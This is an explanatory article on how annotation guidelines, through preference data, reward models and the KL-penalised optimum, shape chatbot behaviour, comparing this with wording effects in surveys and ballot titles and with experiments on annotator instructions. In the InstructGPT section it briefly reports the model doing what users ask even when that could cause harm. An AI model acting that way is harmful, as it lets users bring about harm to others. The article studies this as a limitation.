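# Who Writes the Annotation Guidelines for AI Models: Wording, Influence and Accountability

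## What are annotation guidelines, and how do they reach a model's behaviour?

Annotation guidelines are the written instructions that tell annotators how to judge, rank or write the examples from which an AI model learns. Annotators, whom companies also call raters, labelers or tutors, are people paid to do this work. To build a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, after which it can continue almost any document in almost any manner. They then have annotators judge which answers are better, and adjust the model until it gives more answers like the ones the annotators pick. Developers write the guidelines to shape those choices.

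A single line in the guidelines can change which answer an annotator should prefer. In *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice*, a lecture at Brandeis University, Zhao (2026) gives students two answers to a prompt that asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, in two or three sentences, for a high school student. Answer A is three long textbook sentences: a formal definition, an example about studying on a Saturday instead of going to a concert, and a remark on the idea's importance in economics. Answer B defines opportunity cost as what you give up when you make a choice and adds an example about buying lunch. *Writing great instructions*, a guide from Mercor, a firm that supplies annotators, includes a sample rubric that gives top marks to an answer that is "concise and to the point, without unnecessary details". If the annotator's instructions contained that line, B would win. If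 they instead contained another line from the guide, which asks for "detailed, thoughtful responses" and warns against "short, unhelpful answers", A would have the better claim.

Neither annotator has made a mistake, because the two lines conflict. An author who deletes one line, or ranks one above the other, settles the matter for everyone on the project.

### What the document contains

Mercor recommends that annotation guidelines include project background, a step-by-step workflow, expectations, a style guide, a grading rubric, worked examples and answers to frequent questions. It points clients to OpenAI's Model Spec as an example of a good style guide. The Model Spec is a model specification, a document in which a developer states how its model should behave.

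How annotators rank answers depends mostly on how the guidelines define and order the criteria. In Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, annotators rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order". An accurate answer must be free of errors and include all the relevant information. An annotator who applies this definition will lean towards longer answers, even without a rule about length. Annotators also explain any trade-off in writing, for example when the more accurate of two answers is also the more harmful one.

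Guidelines can be much less detailed than this. Nathan Lambert's *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023), written for a project that compared chatbot answers, asked annotators to use a slider from 1 to 8 to show which of two responses was more helpful, and defined helpful as whatever "you personally find more useful". Instructions like these are descriptive guidelines because they ask for the annotator's own view, whereas prescriptive guidelines tell annotators to apply a stated rule, whatever they think of it. The distinction is not very clear in practice. Lambert's short document also lists faults to look for, such as a response that promises to do the task but never does it, and its slider has no midpoint, so an annotator who sees a tie must still favour one response.

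No author foresees every case, so annotators come back with questions, and the answers become rules. Mercor advises clients to log these rulings in a "clarification tracker", number each version of the instructions, and record which version applied to each piece of work. Otherwise, a developer may train on judgments that follow a rule it has since dropped. Anyone who wants to hold the authors to account therefore needs all the later rulings as well as the original document.

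### From developer to annotator

A developer can employ annotators directly or buy their work from a contracting firm. Lambert, who commissioned such data while at the AI company Hugging Face, describes the second arrangement in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. After signing the contract, the buyer and the firm agree on instructions for each task, in intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. The firm then delivers judgments in weekly batches. A smaller contract, worth about 500,000 dollars, might run for six weeks. The buyer expects to throw away more of the early batches than the late ones, because it spends the first weeks narrowing down what it wants.

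Developers still use this chain. Anthropic wrote in the system card (the technical disclosure that accompanies a new model) for its 2026 model Claude Opus 4.8 that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing; ConductAtlas' *Provision record* reproduces the passage. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes a similar statement about paid contractors from the card for Claude 4. AI raters, which are models that apply written rules in an annotator's place, now do some of the judging. Lambert describes the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models as unknown.

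Annotation instructions are "normally never seen outside the lab", Lambert says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a 2026 lecture. Contracts often restrict the release of the data as well. Apart from leaks, the main exception is a set of instructions that OpenAI published in 2022 and later deleted, though Lambert recovered a copy.

### The InstructGPT instructions

That set belongs to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT and still the best-documented case of a large developer using guidelines. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data firm Scale AI. The contractors first wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained its model GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine answers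 from best to worst. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so contractors produced many comparisons from each set of answers they read. The last stage used 31,000 prompts and no human judgments.

OpenAI told its contractors to weigh helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They were to put helpfulness first for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation of the models, "since this is what we really care about". Ouyang and colleagues explained that a different priority in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to later work.

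Even the evaluation ranking had an exception. Annotators were to prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task looked high-stakes, as with loan applications or medical advice. Each condition depends on an imprecise word like "slightly", which the annotator has to interpret.

Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the model's greatest limitation is that it mostly does what the user asks, even when this could lead to harm. One would expect this behaviour if annotators put helpfulness first, as they did here. But the researchers did not train a second model with the criteria in reverse order, so we can't tell how much of the behaviour came from the instructions and how much from GPT-3 or the prompts.

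InstructGPT's researchers linked one of the model's habits to a particular instruction. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately and listed several possibilities, although the pumpkin would explode. The researchers suspected that it hedged like this partly because they had told annotators to reward "epistemic humility", meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. They thought annotators had then favoured hedged answers, which taught the model to hedge even when there was no doubt. They ran no experiment to test this, but it illustrates how a reasonable instruction can lead to an unwanted habit.

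OpenAI's researchers also had influence beyond the document. They answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and they chose contractors partly by how often the contractors' judgments on a test matched their own. Ouyang and colleagues accordingly wrote that the model was aligned to their own preferences as well as to the contractors', and that the exact effect of different instructions needed more study.

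### From judgments to a score

Preference data records which answer an annotator judged better. Annotators may give a graded judgement, but developers commonly reduce it to a winner and a loser before training.

No developer can put every possible answer in front of a person, so it trains a second model to predict the verdicts. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If rA and rB are the rewards of the two answers, then

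P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

The predicted probability that A wins depends only on the gap between A's reward and B's. It is 50% for a gap of zero, 73% for a gap of 1 and 88% for a gap of 2. In training, each comparison adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the actual winner. Suppose 70 annotators out of 100 choose A, and the model gives A a probability P of winning. The average penalty is then -0.7 ln P - 0.3 ln(1 - P), which is smallest at P = 0.7. So a perfectly fitted reward model reproduces the annotators' split, with a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

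The reward model's single score reflects everything that influenced the annotators' judgments. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among these influences, along with the annotator's culture and the layout of the screen. If annotators prefer long answers, the reward model will score long answers higher, whether or not anyone wrote a rule about length.

### From the score to the model

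Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the chatbot. The chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Annotators take no part in this stage, so the guidelines affect it only through the scores.

A model trained only to maximise its score does best by always giving the top-scoring answer. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of annotators split 51 to 49, where the model would give the majority's answer every time. They call this disappearance of the minority view "preference collapse". *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the same result for any number of answers.

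Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β (beta) times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it had at the start of this stage. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the chatbot's answers lose their variety.

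The best compromise between reward and penalty has an exact form. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short derivation. Write p for the probability of an answer after training, q for its probability before, and r for its reward. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

r - β(ln(p/q) + 1) + constant = 0

and therefore ln p = ln q + r/β + another constant. The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it drops out when one answer's probability is divided by another's:

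odds of A over B after training = starting odds × exp((rA - rB)/β)

Rafailov and colleagues used this relation to remove the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization, fits the chatbot to the annotators' choices in a single step. It is designed to reach the same optimum, so the labels matter just as much.

### A worked example

Suppose annotators split evenly between answers A and B, and a new guideline leads 70% of them to choose A. The reward gap rises from zero to 0.85. If the chatbot started out equally likely to give either answer, then at β = 1 it gives A 70% of the time, as often as the annotators chose it. At β = 0.5 it gives A 84% of the time, and at β = 0.25, 97%.

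If we write the gap as ln(0.7/0.3), the formula multiplies the starting odds by 0.7/0.3 raised to the power 1/β. Halving β squares this factor, and doubling β takes its square root. At β = 2, the guideline's effect is smaller, and A's probability is only 60%.

So a change of 20 percentage points among annotators can become a change of 10 or 47 points in the model, depending on a setting that the people who run the training choose, not on the guideline's wording. The guideline's author may never learn what that setting was.

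Starting odds matter as much as β. The table applies the same guideline change to chatbots that begin with different habits.

| Share of A before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 23% |
| 20% | 37% | 58% | 88% |
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 97% |
| 80% | 90% | 96% | 99% |

A guideline quickly has its intended effect when it favours an answer the model already leans towards. If it favours an answer the model almost never gives, the same change in annotators' preferences may barely affect the model's behaviour. Xiao and colleagues point out more generally that the trained model matches the annotators' split only when β is 1 and the starting odds are even. In their example of a mismatch, people prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, but the model prefers them by 90% to 10%. By the formula, this would happen at β = 1 if the model started with a 79% preference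 for apples.

### What the example leaves out

The calculation assumes two possible answers, a reward model that fits the annotators perfectly, and training that reaches the optimum. None of these assumptions holds exactly in real systems.

A starting model rarely gives two full-length texts equal odds. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model's preference between the two answers was very often close to 0% or 100%. They think length may be the reason, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its words and falls steeply as the text grows. The example makes more sense if A and B stand for kinds of answer, such as hedged and direct ones. The formula still holds for kinds if all answers of one kind receive the same reward, which is another idealisation.

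When many answers are available, a third can overtake both A and B. If the reward model happens to overrate a feature that no guideline mentions, the chatbot will move towards answers with that feature, and whether A beats B will no longer matter much.

InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the annotators they had learned from 72% of the time and those of other annotators 70% of the time, close to the rate of about 73% at which annotators agreed with each other. It was harder to capture how annotators would split on a given pair, because most comparisons went to a single contractor to save money. The reward model had to infer a 70 to 30 split from similar pairs. Through this inference, an instruction can reach the model in weakened form or spread to questions its author never had in mind, as seems to have happened with the pumpkin. Single verdicts also don't record how strongly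 annotators hold their preferences, so seventy who firmly prefer A and thirty who firmly prefer B produce the same records as a hundred who each lean slightly towards A.

Finally, training may stop early or aim at an optimum the chatbot cannot reach. Stopping early leaves the model between its original behaviour and the new target, which Xiao and colleagues point out reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, because the target itself is distorted. When the ideal distribution is out of reach, a small β can make things worse than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the case in which an answer either passes or fails, and finds that a small β then favours models that repeat a few passing answers over models that keep their variety.

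Evidence from trained models supports the general pattern in the example, though it does not confirm the particular percentages. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites findings that training on preferences narrows the range of a model's answers, and that annotators tend to favour the more typical of two equally correct answers. The second finding complicates the example, because it means that reward and starting odds often rise together and that the 50% baseline was never quite neutral. Training does not always narrow the range, however. In the paper's own experiments with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the models' answers were too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

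## How much does wording change the answers people give in surveys and at the ballot?

The worked example above assumed that a new guideline moves annotators from an even split to 70% in favour of one answer. Long before chatbots existed, survey researchers were studying whether a few words can move people that far. They call it a wording effect when the phrasing of a question changes people's answers but its subject stays the same. Effects of 10 to 20 percentage points are common in their experiments, and a few are much larger. However, most of these experiments involve people who know little about the subject and see only one text.

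### The split-sample experiment

Researchers can measure a wording effect with a split-sample experiment, in which they write two or more versions of a question, randomly assign each participant one version, and compare the answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so if the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is responsible. Asking the same people both versions is a poor way to measure the effect, because they remember their first answer and try to be consistent.

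In a small survey, chance alone can produce a sizeable gap between the answers to two versions of a question. With 400 people per version and opinion evenly divided, results for two identical questions would differ by up to 7 points in 19 experiments out of 20. An experiment of that size can detect a large wording effect but will often miss one of 3 or 4 points.

The best-known example dates from 1941, when Donald Rugg reported on two versions of a question about public speeches against democracy. When asked whether the United States should allow such speeches, 62% of Americans said it should not, but when asked whether it should forbid them, only 46% said it should. Not allowing something amounts to forbidding it, yet at least 16% of the public apparently would neither allow the speeches nor forbid them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s. Americans had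 become more tolerant, but the gap remained. In 1974, about 44% would not allow the speeches and about 28% would forbid them.

Kenneth Rasinski found a bigger gap in 1989, using national surveys from the mid-1980s. Between a fifth and a quarter of respondents said the government spent too little on "welfare", while nearly two thirds said it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". Wording alone probably doesn't explain this gap of around 40 points. "Welfare" makes people think of particular government programmes, whereas "assistance to the poor" could include job training or school meals, so some respondents may have been answering a different question.

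### Rival titles for the same measure

Ballot titles are the short official descriptions of measures that voters read on the ballot. They are a more practical test of wording than survey questions because the people who write ballot titles often want a particular result. *You Want To Spend My Money How?* (Braidwood, 2016) builds on the best-known experiment of this kind, by the political scientists Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan.

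Burnett and Kogan put two ballot measures to 6,101 Americans in the summer of 2010. One was California's ban on same-sex marriage, described using an earlier official wording and the one from 2008. The other would have lifted a ban on public funding of abortion, described either in Colorado's wording or in one adapted from a Washington State measure. In both descriptions of the marriage ban, they stated that it would have no effect on public finances, because the original descriptions differed on this point and that could have influenced votes.

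The wording changed support for both measures enough that it could decide a real election. Burnett told Lucas (2026), in *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast*, that he and Kogan had deliberately picked issues on which most voters should have been hard to persuade. But the wording had much less effect on participants who also learned which prominent interest groups had endorsed each side.

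Voters may rarely check a slanted title against the measure itself. In a smaller follow-up in 2012, Burnett and Kogan placed a clearly visible link to the full text just below the summary, and only 6% of participants opened it.

Hastings and Cann (2014) also tested wording on same-sex marriage in *Ballot Titles and Voter Decision Making on Ballot Questions*. They showed 828 people the same ballot question under one of two titles, "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry" or "Protect Marriage". The Journalist's Resource reports in *State ballot questions and the power of wording* that about 39% voted yes under the first title and just over 50% under the second. If the two groups were equal in size, the margin of error on that gap is about 7 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from roughly 4 to 18 points.

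Few of these people changed sides. The title mostly influenced whether supporters of the measure voted on it or abstained. The effect was pronounced among people without any college education, but small or absent among college graduates.

Hastings and Cann also point out that every ballot title frames its measure. We can't tell from their experiment which of the two results was distorted, because neither group saw a neutral title, and it may be impossible to write one.

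Figures can sway people as much as words can. In a 2021 study by Ted Rossier, summarised in The Journalist's Resource's *Ballot measures* (2022), 60% of participants supported a tax increase for schools described as an additional "one cent per dollar", but only a third supported one described as "a 22 percent increase". Both descriptions can be accurate, because adding one cent to a tax of 4.5 cents on the dollar raises it by 22%. Rossier recruited his 502 participants through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to the electorate, but the recruitment method doesn't explain a 27-point gap between randomly assigned groups.

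### Unclear wording and missing facts

Some ballot questions change votes because people don't understand them. In 2016, Pennsylvania's legislature asked voters to raise the retirement age for state judges, but the question left out the current age, so voters who didn't already know it couldn't tell that the measure would raise it. Yost (2021), in *Ballot Initiatives*, describes a test in which the Franklin and Marshall College Poll randomly gave registered voters one of three wordings. Of those given the official question, 64% said they would vote yes, compared with 45% for the question originally planned for that year's primary and 37% for a plain-language version written by the pollsters.

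The pollsters ran a similar test in 2021, when Pennsylvanians were about to vote on whether the legislature could end a disaster emergency without the governor's approval. The governor's Department of State had written the question, and described the change as "removing the existing check and balance". Yost reports in *Ballot Initiative Experiment* that 31% of respondents would vote yes to this wording and 42% to a plain one.

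In this second test, the pollsters also randomly gave some respondents background information about emergency declarations. The information raised the yes vote from 25% to 37% among those who read the official question, but it stayed at 42% among those who read the plain one. The gap between the wordings was therefore 17 points for people without the information and 5 for people with it. The plain question seems to have already given respondents most of what they needed.

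Difficult language usually reduces support for a ballot measure, at least in the laboratory. In *Predicting Vote Choice and Election Outcomes from Ballot Wording* (Shulman and colleagues, 2022), 240 registered voters in Ohio voted on little-known measures from other states' ballots. They were more likely to support measures written in common words, and tended to reject or skip those full of jargon. But Lucas reports that when Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, compared 800 real measures, the more complex ones were somewhat more likely to pass. Real measures also differ in subject, sponsors and campaign spending, and Ballotpedia's comparison doesn't separate the effects of these from the effect of language. Shulman and colleagues chose measures without campaign spending, so their result is the better guide to how wording affects voters who have no other information.

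Adding a detail can also increase support for a measure. Braidwood asked participants about a $1.75 monthly rise in waste collection fees, and told only some of them what the money would pay for. He kept both versions to 53 words so length could not explain the result. Across his two experiments, people were more willing to pay when the measure specified how the government would spend the money.

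*The effect of information provision on popular support for gender-related legislation* (Hellwege, Viskupič and Wiltse, 2025) describes an experiment in South Dakota, which was going to vote in November 2024 on replacing male pronouns in its constitution. That April, the researchers asked registered voters how they would vote on an amendment "to use gender-neutral language". Half the voters also read, in brackets, that this meant, for example, changing "he" to "the Governor". Adding the example raised predicted support from 30% to 46%.

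Support rose from 11% to 19% among Republicans, from 37% to 53% among Independents and from 74% to 84% among Democrats. The odds of supporting the amendment nearly doubled in each group, although the gains ranged from 8 to 16 percentage points. The odds rose by similar amounts partly because the researchers' statistical model estimates a single effect for everyone. Still, the figures illustrate how the same proportional change in odds moves a divided group by more points than a group that already leans heavily one way, as in the worked example.

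Hellwege and colleagues suggest that the amendment, which 57.4% of voters rejected, might have fared differently if interest groups had supplied this kind of information. That is possible, but even among participants who read the example, support fell short of a majority.

### Why a few words can change an answer

Political scientists often explain these results with an expectancy formula, which treats an attitude as a sum of separate considerations:

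attitude = v1 × w1 + v2 × w2 + v3 × w3 + ...

Each v is a person's positive or negative evaluation of one aspect of the proposal, and each w is the weight that aspect has in their answer. Wording can bring a new consideration to mind or change the weight of an existing one without necessarily changing the person's evaluations.

A hypothetical survey respondent has to say whether the government should spend more on the poor. She likes the idea of helping people in need, but she dislikes the cost and worries that payments discourage work.

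| Consideration | Evaluation | Weight after reading "assistance to the poor" | Weight after reading "welfare" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people in need | +3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Costs taxpayers money | -1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| May discourage work | -2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Attitude** | | **+1.2** | **-0.7** |

She supports the spending under one name and opposes it under the other, though she hasn't changed her mind about its merits. She holds all three views at once, and any question will bring some of them to mind, so asking which answer reflects her "real" opinion may not tell us much.

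The formula also suggests that people whose reasons all favor one side should be hard to sway. As long as the weights add up to 1, the attitude is an average of the evaluations, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest. If our respondent had rated the three aspects +3, +1 and +2, no choice of weights could have made her an opponent. Wording can reverse an answer only when a person has reasons on both sides, or when the wording introduces a new consideration that favors the other side.

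Endorsements weaken the effect of wording by taking some of the weight from other considerations. Suppose the respondent learns that a group she trusts supports the spending. She rates this endorsement at +2 and gives it 60% of the weight in her decision, leaving 40% for her original considerations. Her attitude becomes 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 2, or about +1.7, under the first wording, and 0.4 × (-0.7) + 0.6 × 2, or about +0.9, under the second. The gap shrinks from 1.9 to less than 0.8, and she now supports the spending under either name. Burnett and Kogan observed this pattern, although their experiment did not measure anyone's weights.

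Some results don't fit this explanation as well. Many of the Pennsylvanians who read the question about judges seem to have misunderstood the proposal rather than weighed it differently. In South Dakota, the example may have changed people's evaluation by showing them that the amendment was narrower than they had feared. Explaining abstention requires an extra assumption, such as that people skip a question when their attitude is close to zero.

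People also may not weigh good and bad points evenly. *All or Nothing* randomly varied how people were asked about real ballot measures from 2022, and found a bias towards the negative when one measure contained several provisions. The bias was strongest on the most complex and least polarised issue.

### Do the effects survive a real campaign?

Participants in a survey experiment usually see a ballot measure for the first time, answer within seconds and hear from nobody who disagrees with the text. Real voters may have weeks to think, and campaigns spend heavily to tell them what the ballot title leaves out. Braidwood acknowledges this weakness in his own experiments, though he adds that many voters don't decide until the eve of the election or later.

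Jay Barth, Burnett and Janine Parry surveyed Arkansas voters one or two weeks before the 2014 and 2016 elections and found that only about one in four knew of even one measure on the coming ballot, according to The Journalist's Resource. For the rest, reading the ballot was similar to taking part in a survey experiment. Their situation may even have been worse, since measures often come at the end of a long ballot. Ned Augenblick and Scott Nicholson estimated that moving measures to the top of the ballot in San Diego County would have cut the share of "no" votes by an average of 3.2 percentage points.

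In the November 2010 election, a printing failure in Fresno County, California, left court-ordered changes to the wording of two propositions off the ballot. The county's residents voted on the old wording while the rest of the state voted on the new one, which gave researchers a rare chance to observe wording effects in an actual election. *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* (Binder, Childers and Johnson, 2015) found that the wording affected the vote on Proposition 22, a little-noticed measure about the division of tax revenue. It found no statistically significant effect for Proposition 23, which would have overturned the state's global-warming law and attracted a vigorous campaign.

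This is stronger evidence about elections than any survey experiment, but it comes from two ballot measures in one county. Fresno's wording was not assigned at random, and its residents may have differed from other Californians in ways the comparison could not fully adjust for. A statistically insignificant result also doesn't rule out a small effect, which could decide a close race.

Campaign information can also change how people vote, though it doesn't always make their views more considered. Joshua Dyck and Shanna Pearson-Merkowitz gave some participants a short argument for or against a measure before asking how they would vote. The Journalist's Resource reports that, across six issues, arguments against a measure cut support by roughly 9 to 24 points and had a larger effect than arguments in favour. A campaign can therefore override the effect of a measure's title and replace it with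 one just as large.

Pennsylvania's vote on judges shows how hard it is to tell these influences apart afterwards. The official question won 64% support in a September 2016 poll, but the measure passed in November by only 51% to 49%. Yost thinks news coverage of the wording, and of a court case about it, taught voters what the question left out. That is plausible, and it would mean the wording effect shrank because people found out about it. However, the poll sampled from all registered voters, only some of whom voted in November, and opinion could have shifted for other reasons.

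California had a similar dispute in 2026 over Proposition 39, which would have required voters to show identification. The state's attorney general, a Democrat, changed its description from "Establishes additional voter identification and citizenship verification requirements" to one that began with "Prohibits", and a judge upheld the change. The measure's title in the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 39* (2026) was therefore "Prohibits Citizens From Voting Unless They Present Government-Issued Identification".

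Supporters had pointed to a poll in which 56% of Californians favoured requiring identification. After the change, a Berkeley poll found voters divided over the measure (NBC Palm Springs, *California Voters Divided on Propositions 39 and 40, New Poll Finds*, 2026). CBS News (2026) projected that voters had rejected it in November.

The new title was not necessarily the cause of the defeat, because voters had also been through a campaign by then. In the poll that supporters cited, support dropped to 39% without any change of title when respondents heard that Carl DeMaio, a Republican legislator, backed the measure and that it could suppress turnout, LAist reported.

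Burnett told Lucas that we can never know for certain whether wording decided a real election, because that would require running the election twice. But developers can test how a guideline affects their annotators by giving half of them a different one.

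## Do the instructions given to annotators change their labels and the trained model?

Researchers have run this kind of test on annotators since at least 2021. Instructions change labels, sometimes by as much as question wording changes survey answers, and small models trained on those labels change too. But nobody appears to have varied the guidelines for preference data and then trained a current chatbot on the resulting labels.

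### How detailed do guidelines have to be?

The distinction between prescriptive and descriptive guidelines comes from Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. To illustrate it, they randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. One group answered a descriptive question about their personal feelings. The other two judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, one using a short definition and the other using detailed guidelines.

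| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria question with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Criteria question with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for agreement by chance. One label was much more common than the other, so annotators who labelled at random in the same proportions would still have agreed about 70% of the time. Kappa measures how much of the gap between that rate and perfect agreement the annotators closed. It was about a fifth when they labelled by personal feelings and more than three quarters when they followed detailed guidelines.

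Annotators who had the short definition agreed with each other no more often than those who went by their feelings, and the same posts tended to divide both groups. A developer who tells annotators to prefer the less harmful answer, and defines harm in a sentence, is therefore probably collecting the annotators' own opinions about harm.

High agreement among annotators doesn't make a label correct. Two sets of detailed guidelines with opposite rules could both produce high agreement, because each group of annotators would follow the choices of whoever wrote its guidelines.

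Some changes to instructions affect labels more than others. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) had workers mark the important words in film reviews and quiz questions. Describing these words as supporting the answer or as critical for predicting it made no clear difference, perhaps because both phrases left "important" undefined. But workers who saw four examples with long marked passages marked significantly more text than workers whose examples had only a few marked words. Workers marked the least text when the instructions gave them a precise test, which was to mark a word only if removing it would make them less confident of the answer.

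Examples in the instructions can also narrow what annotators write. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 benchmarks, or standard tests for language models, with questions written by paid workers. On average, 73% of the examples in a benchmark's instructions shared one simple phrasing, and so did about 61% of the questions workers then wrote. For a benchmark about how long events last, every example used "how long", as did 88% of the workers' questions.

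People who write questions about duration would often use "how long" even without seeing examples. To check whether the examples had an effect, Parmar and colleagues compared questions that workers wrote with and without them for two of the benchmarks. The usual phrasing was much rarer without examples, so the examples were at least partly responsible for it.

### Two ways to ask about the same rule

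Suppose a school bans meals that have any of three features, such as high sugar content. An annotator could look at a photograph of a meal and say whether it breaks the rule, or could say which of the three features the meal has and have a computer apply the rule. Logically, the two methods should give the same result.

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that labels differed depending on whether annotators were asked about an item's features or asked directly whether it broke a rule. The researchers invented a school meal policy, a dress code, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and a policy for comments in an online forum. For each, they collected labels for 2,000 images or texts, with 20 people labeling each item by each method. Asking about features produced more violations in all four settings. The average difference was less than 8 percentage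 points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs.

The gap was widest for the meals that annotators disagreed about most, 63% of which received significantly different labels under the two methods. Telling the people who judged features what their answers would be used for, such as deciding whether a meal was healthy and wholesome, did not remove the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues think people give the benefit of the doubt when deciding whether someone broke a rule, because a mistake could harm that person, whereas a mistake about a meal's sugar content would not.

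Developers face the same choice when they write safety guidelines. Even if a rule bans all medical advice, annotators may report more violations when asked whether an answer contains medical advice than when asked whether it breaks the rule.

### Layout and order

Labels can change even when the definitions stay the same. In a 2022 experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues, annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first, but 39.3% when it followed a question about offensive language. The order made little difference to the share of tweets labelled offensive, which was 35.4% and 33.8% respectively.

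Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), who report these figures in *Annotation Sensitivity*, followed them up with a larger experiment. They randomly assigned each of 917 annotators in the United States to one of five screen layouts. All the annotators read the same definitions and examples in a tutorial, and each labelled up to 50 tweets. The researchers collected three judgments of each of 3,000 tweets under every layout.

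| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Each tweet: hate speech, then offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Each tweet: offensive language, then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

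The layout changed how often annotators used each label by about 7 points. Annotators used both labels least when the two questions shared a screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common arrangement in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. Annotators who went through all their tweets twice, once for each label, used a label more often when it came in the first round. The researchers suggest tiredness may have made the second round less reliable.

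An author who wanted fewer hate-speech labels could therefore get them without changing the definition of hate speech. Guideline reviewers would need to see the annotation screens as well as the text.

### Do small models learn the difference?

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on the labels from each layout. They used BERT, an early language model, with 2,250 tweets for training and the other 750 for testing, and repeated the training ten times. The models labelled the test tweets differently. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language and from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

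It isn't clear how much of this came from the layouts. A model that had learned labelling patterns specific to one layout should do best on test labels from that layout, but these models didn't. Each layout also had its own annotators, and the researchers did not collect a second set of labels under any layout, so we can't tell how much two models would have differed just because different people labelled their training data. The experiment is good evidence that layout changes labels but weaker evidence that it changes models, and it did not test definitions.

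Balagopalan and colleagues provide better evidence for this second step, because they could predict the direction of the change. Annotators who were asked about features labeled too many violations, and models trained on their labels wrongly predicted more violations in all four settings. This reduced accuracy as much as adding random errors to 20% to 40% of the training labels. For forum comments, asking annotators directly about the rule improved a small model's accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by only 2.1%.

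The habits that annotators pick up from examples can also limit a model. Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions with the usual phrasing, then tested them on questions without it. Across the six benchmarks with reported results for both sizes of their main model, the smaller version scored on average about 16% lower on the unfamiliar questions, and the larger version 8% lower.

These are old models with narrow tasks, such as flagging a comment or answering a question about a passage. Annotators who compare a chatbot's answers may have to weigh several criteria at once.

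### Changing the question for preference data

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the whole chain from instructions to labels to trained model. Participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. A path could score well in the short run by picking up a coin, even if heading for the destination would have been wiser.

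Everyone learned the scoring system first. The researchers then changed only the question that participants answered about each pair of paths, with nine people per version:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The question about immediate outcomes made people pay slightly more attention to the points scored along the path, and this effect was statistically significant. The question about decision-making had no statistically significant effect. The researchers also used the answers to train reward functions, which score the vehicle's behaviour much as a reward model scores a chatbot's responses. Reward functions trained on answers to either reworded question led to near-optimal driving more often than those trained on answers to the neutral question.

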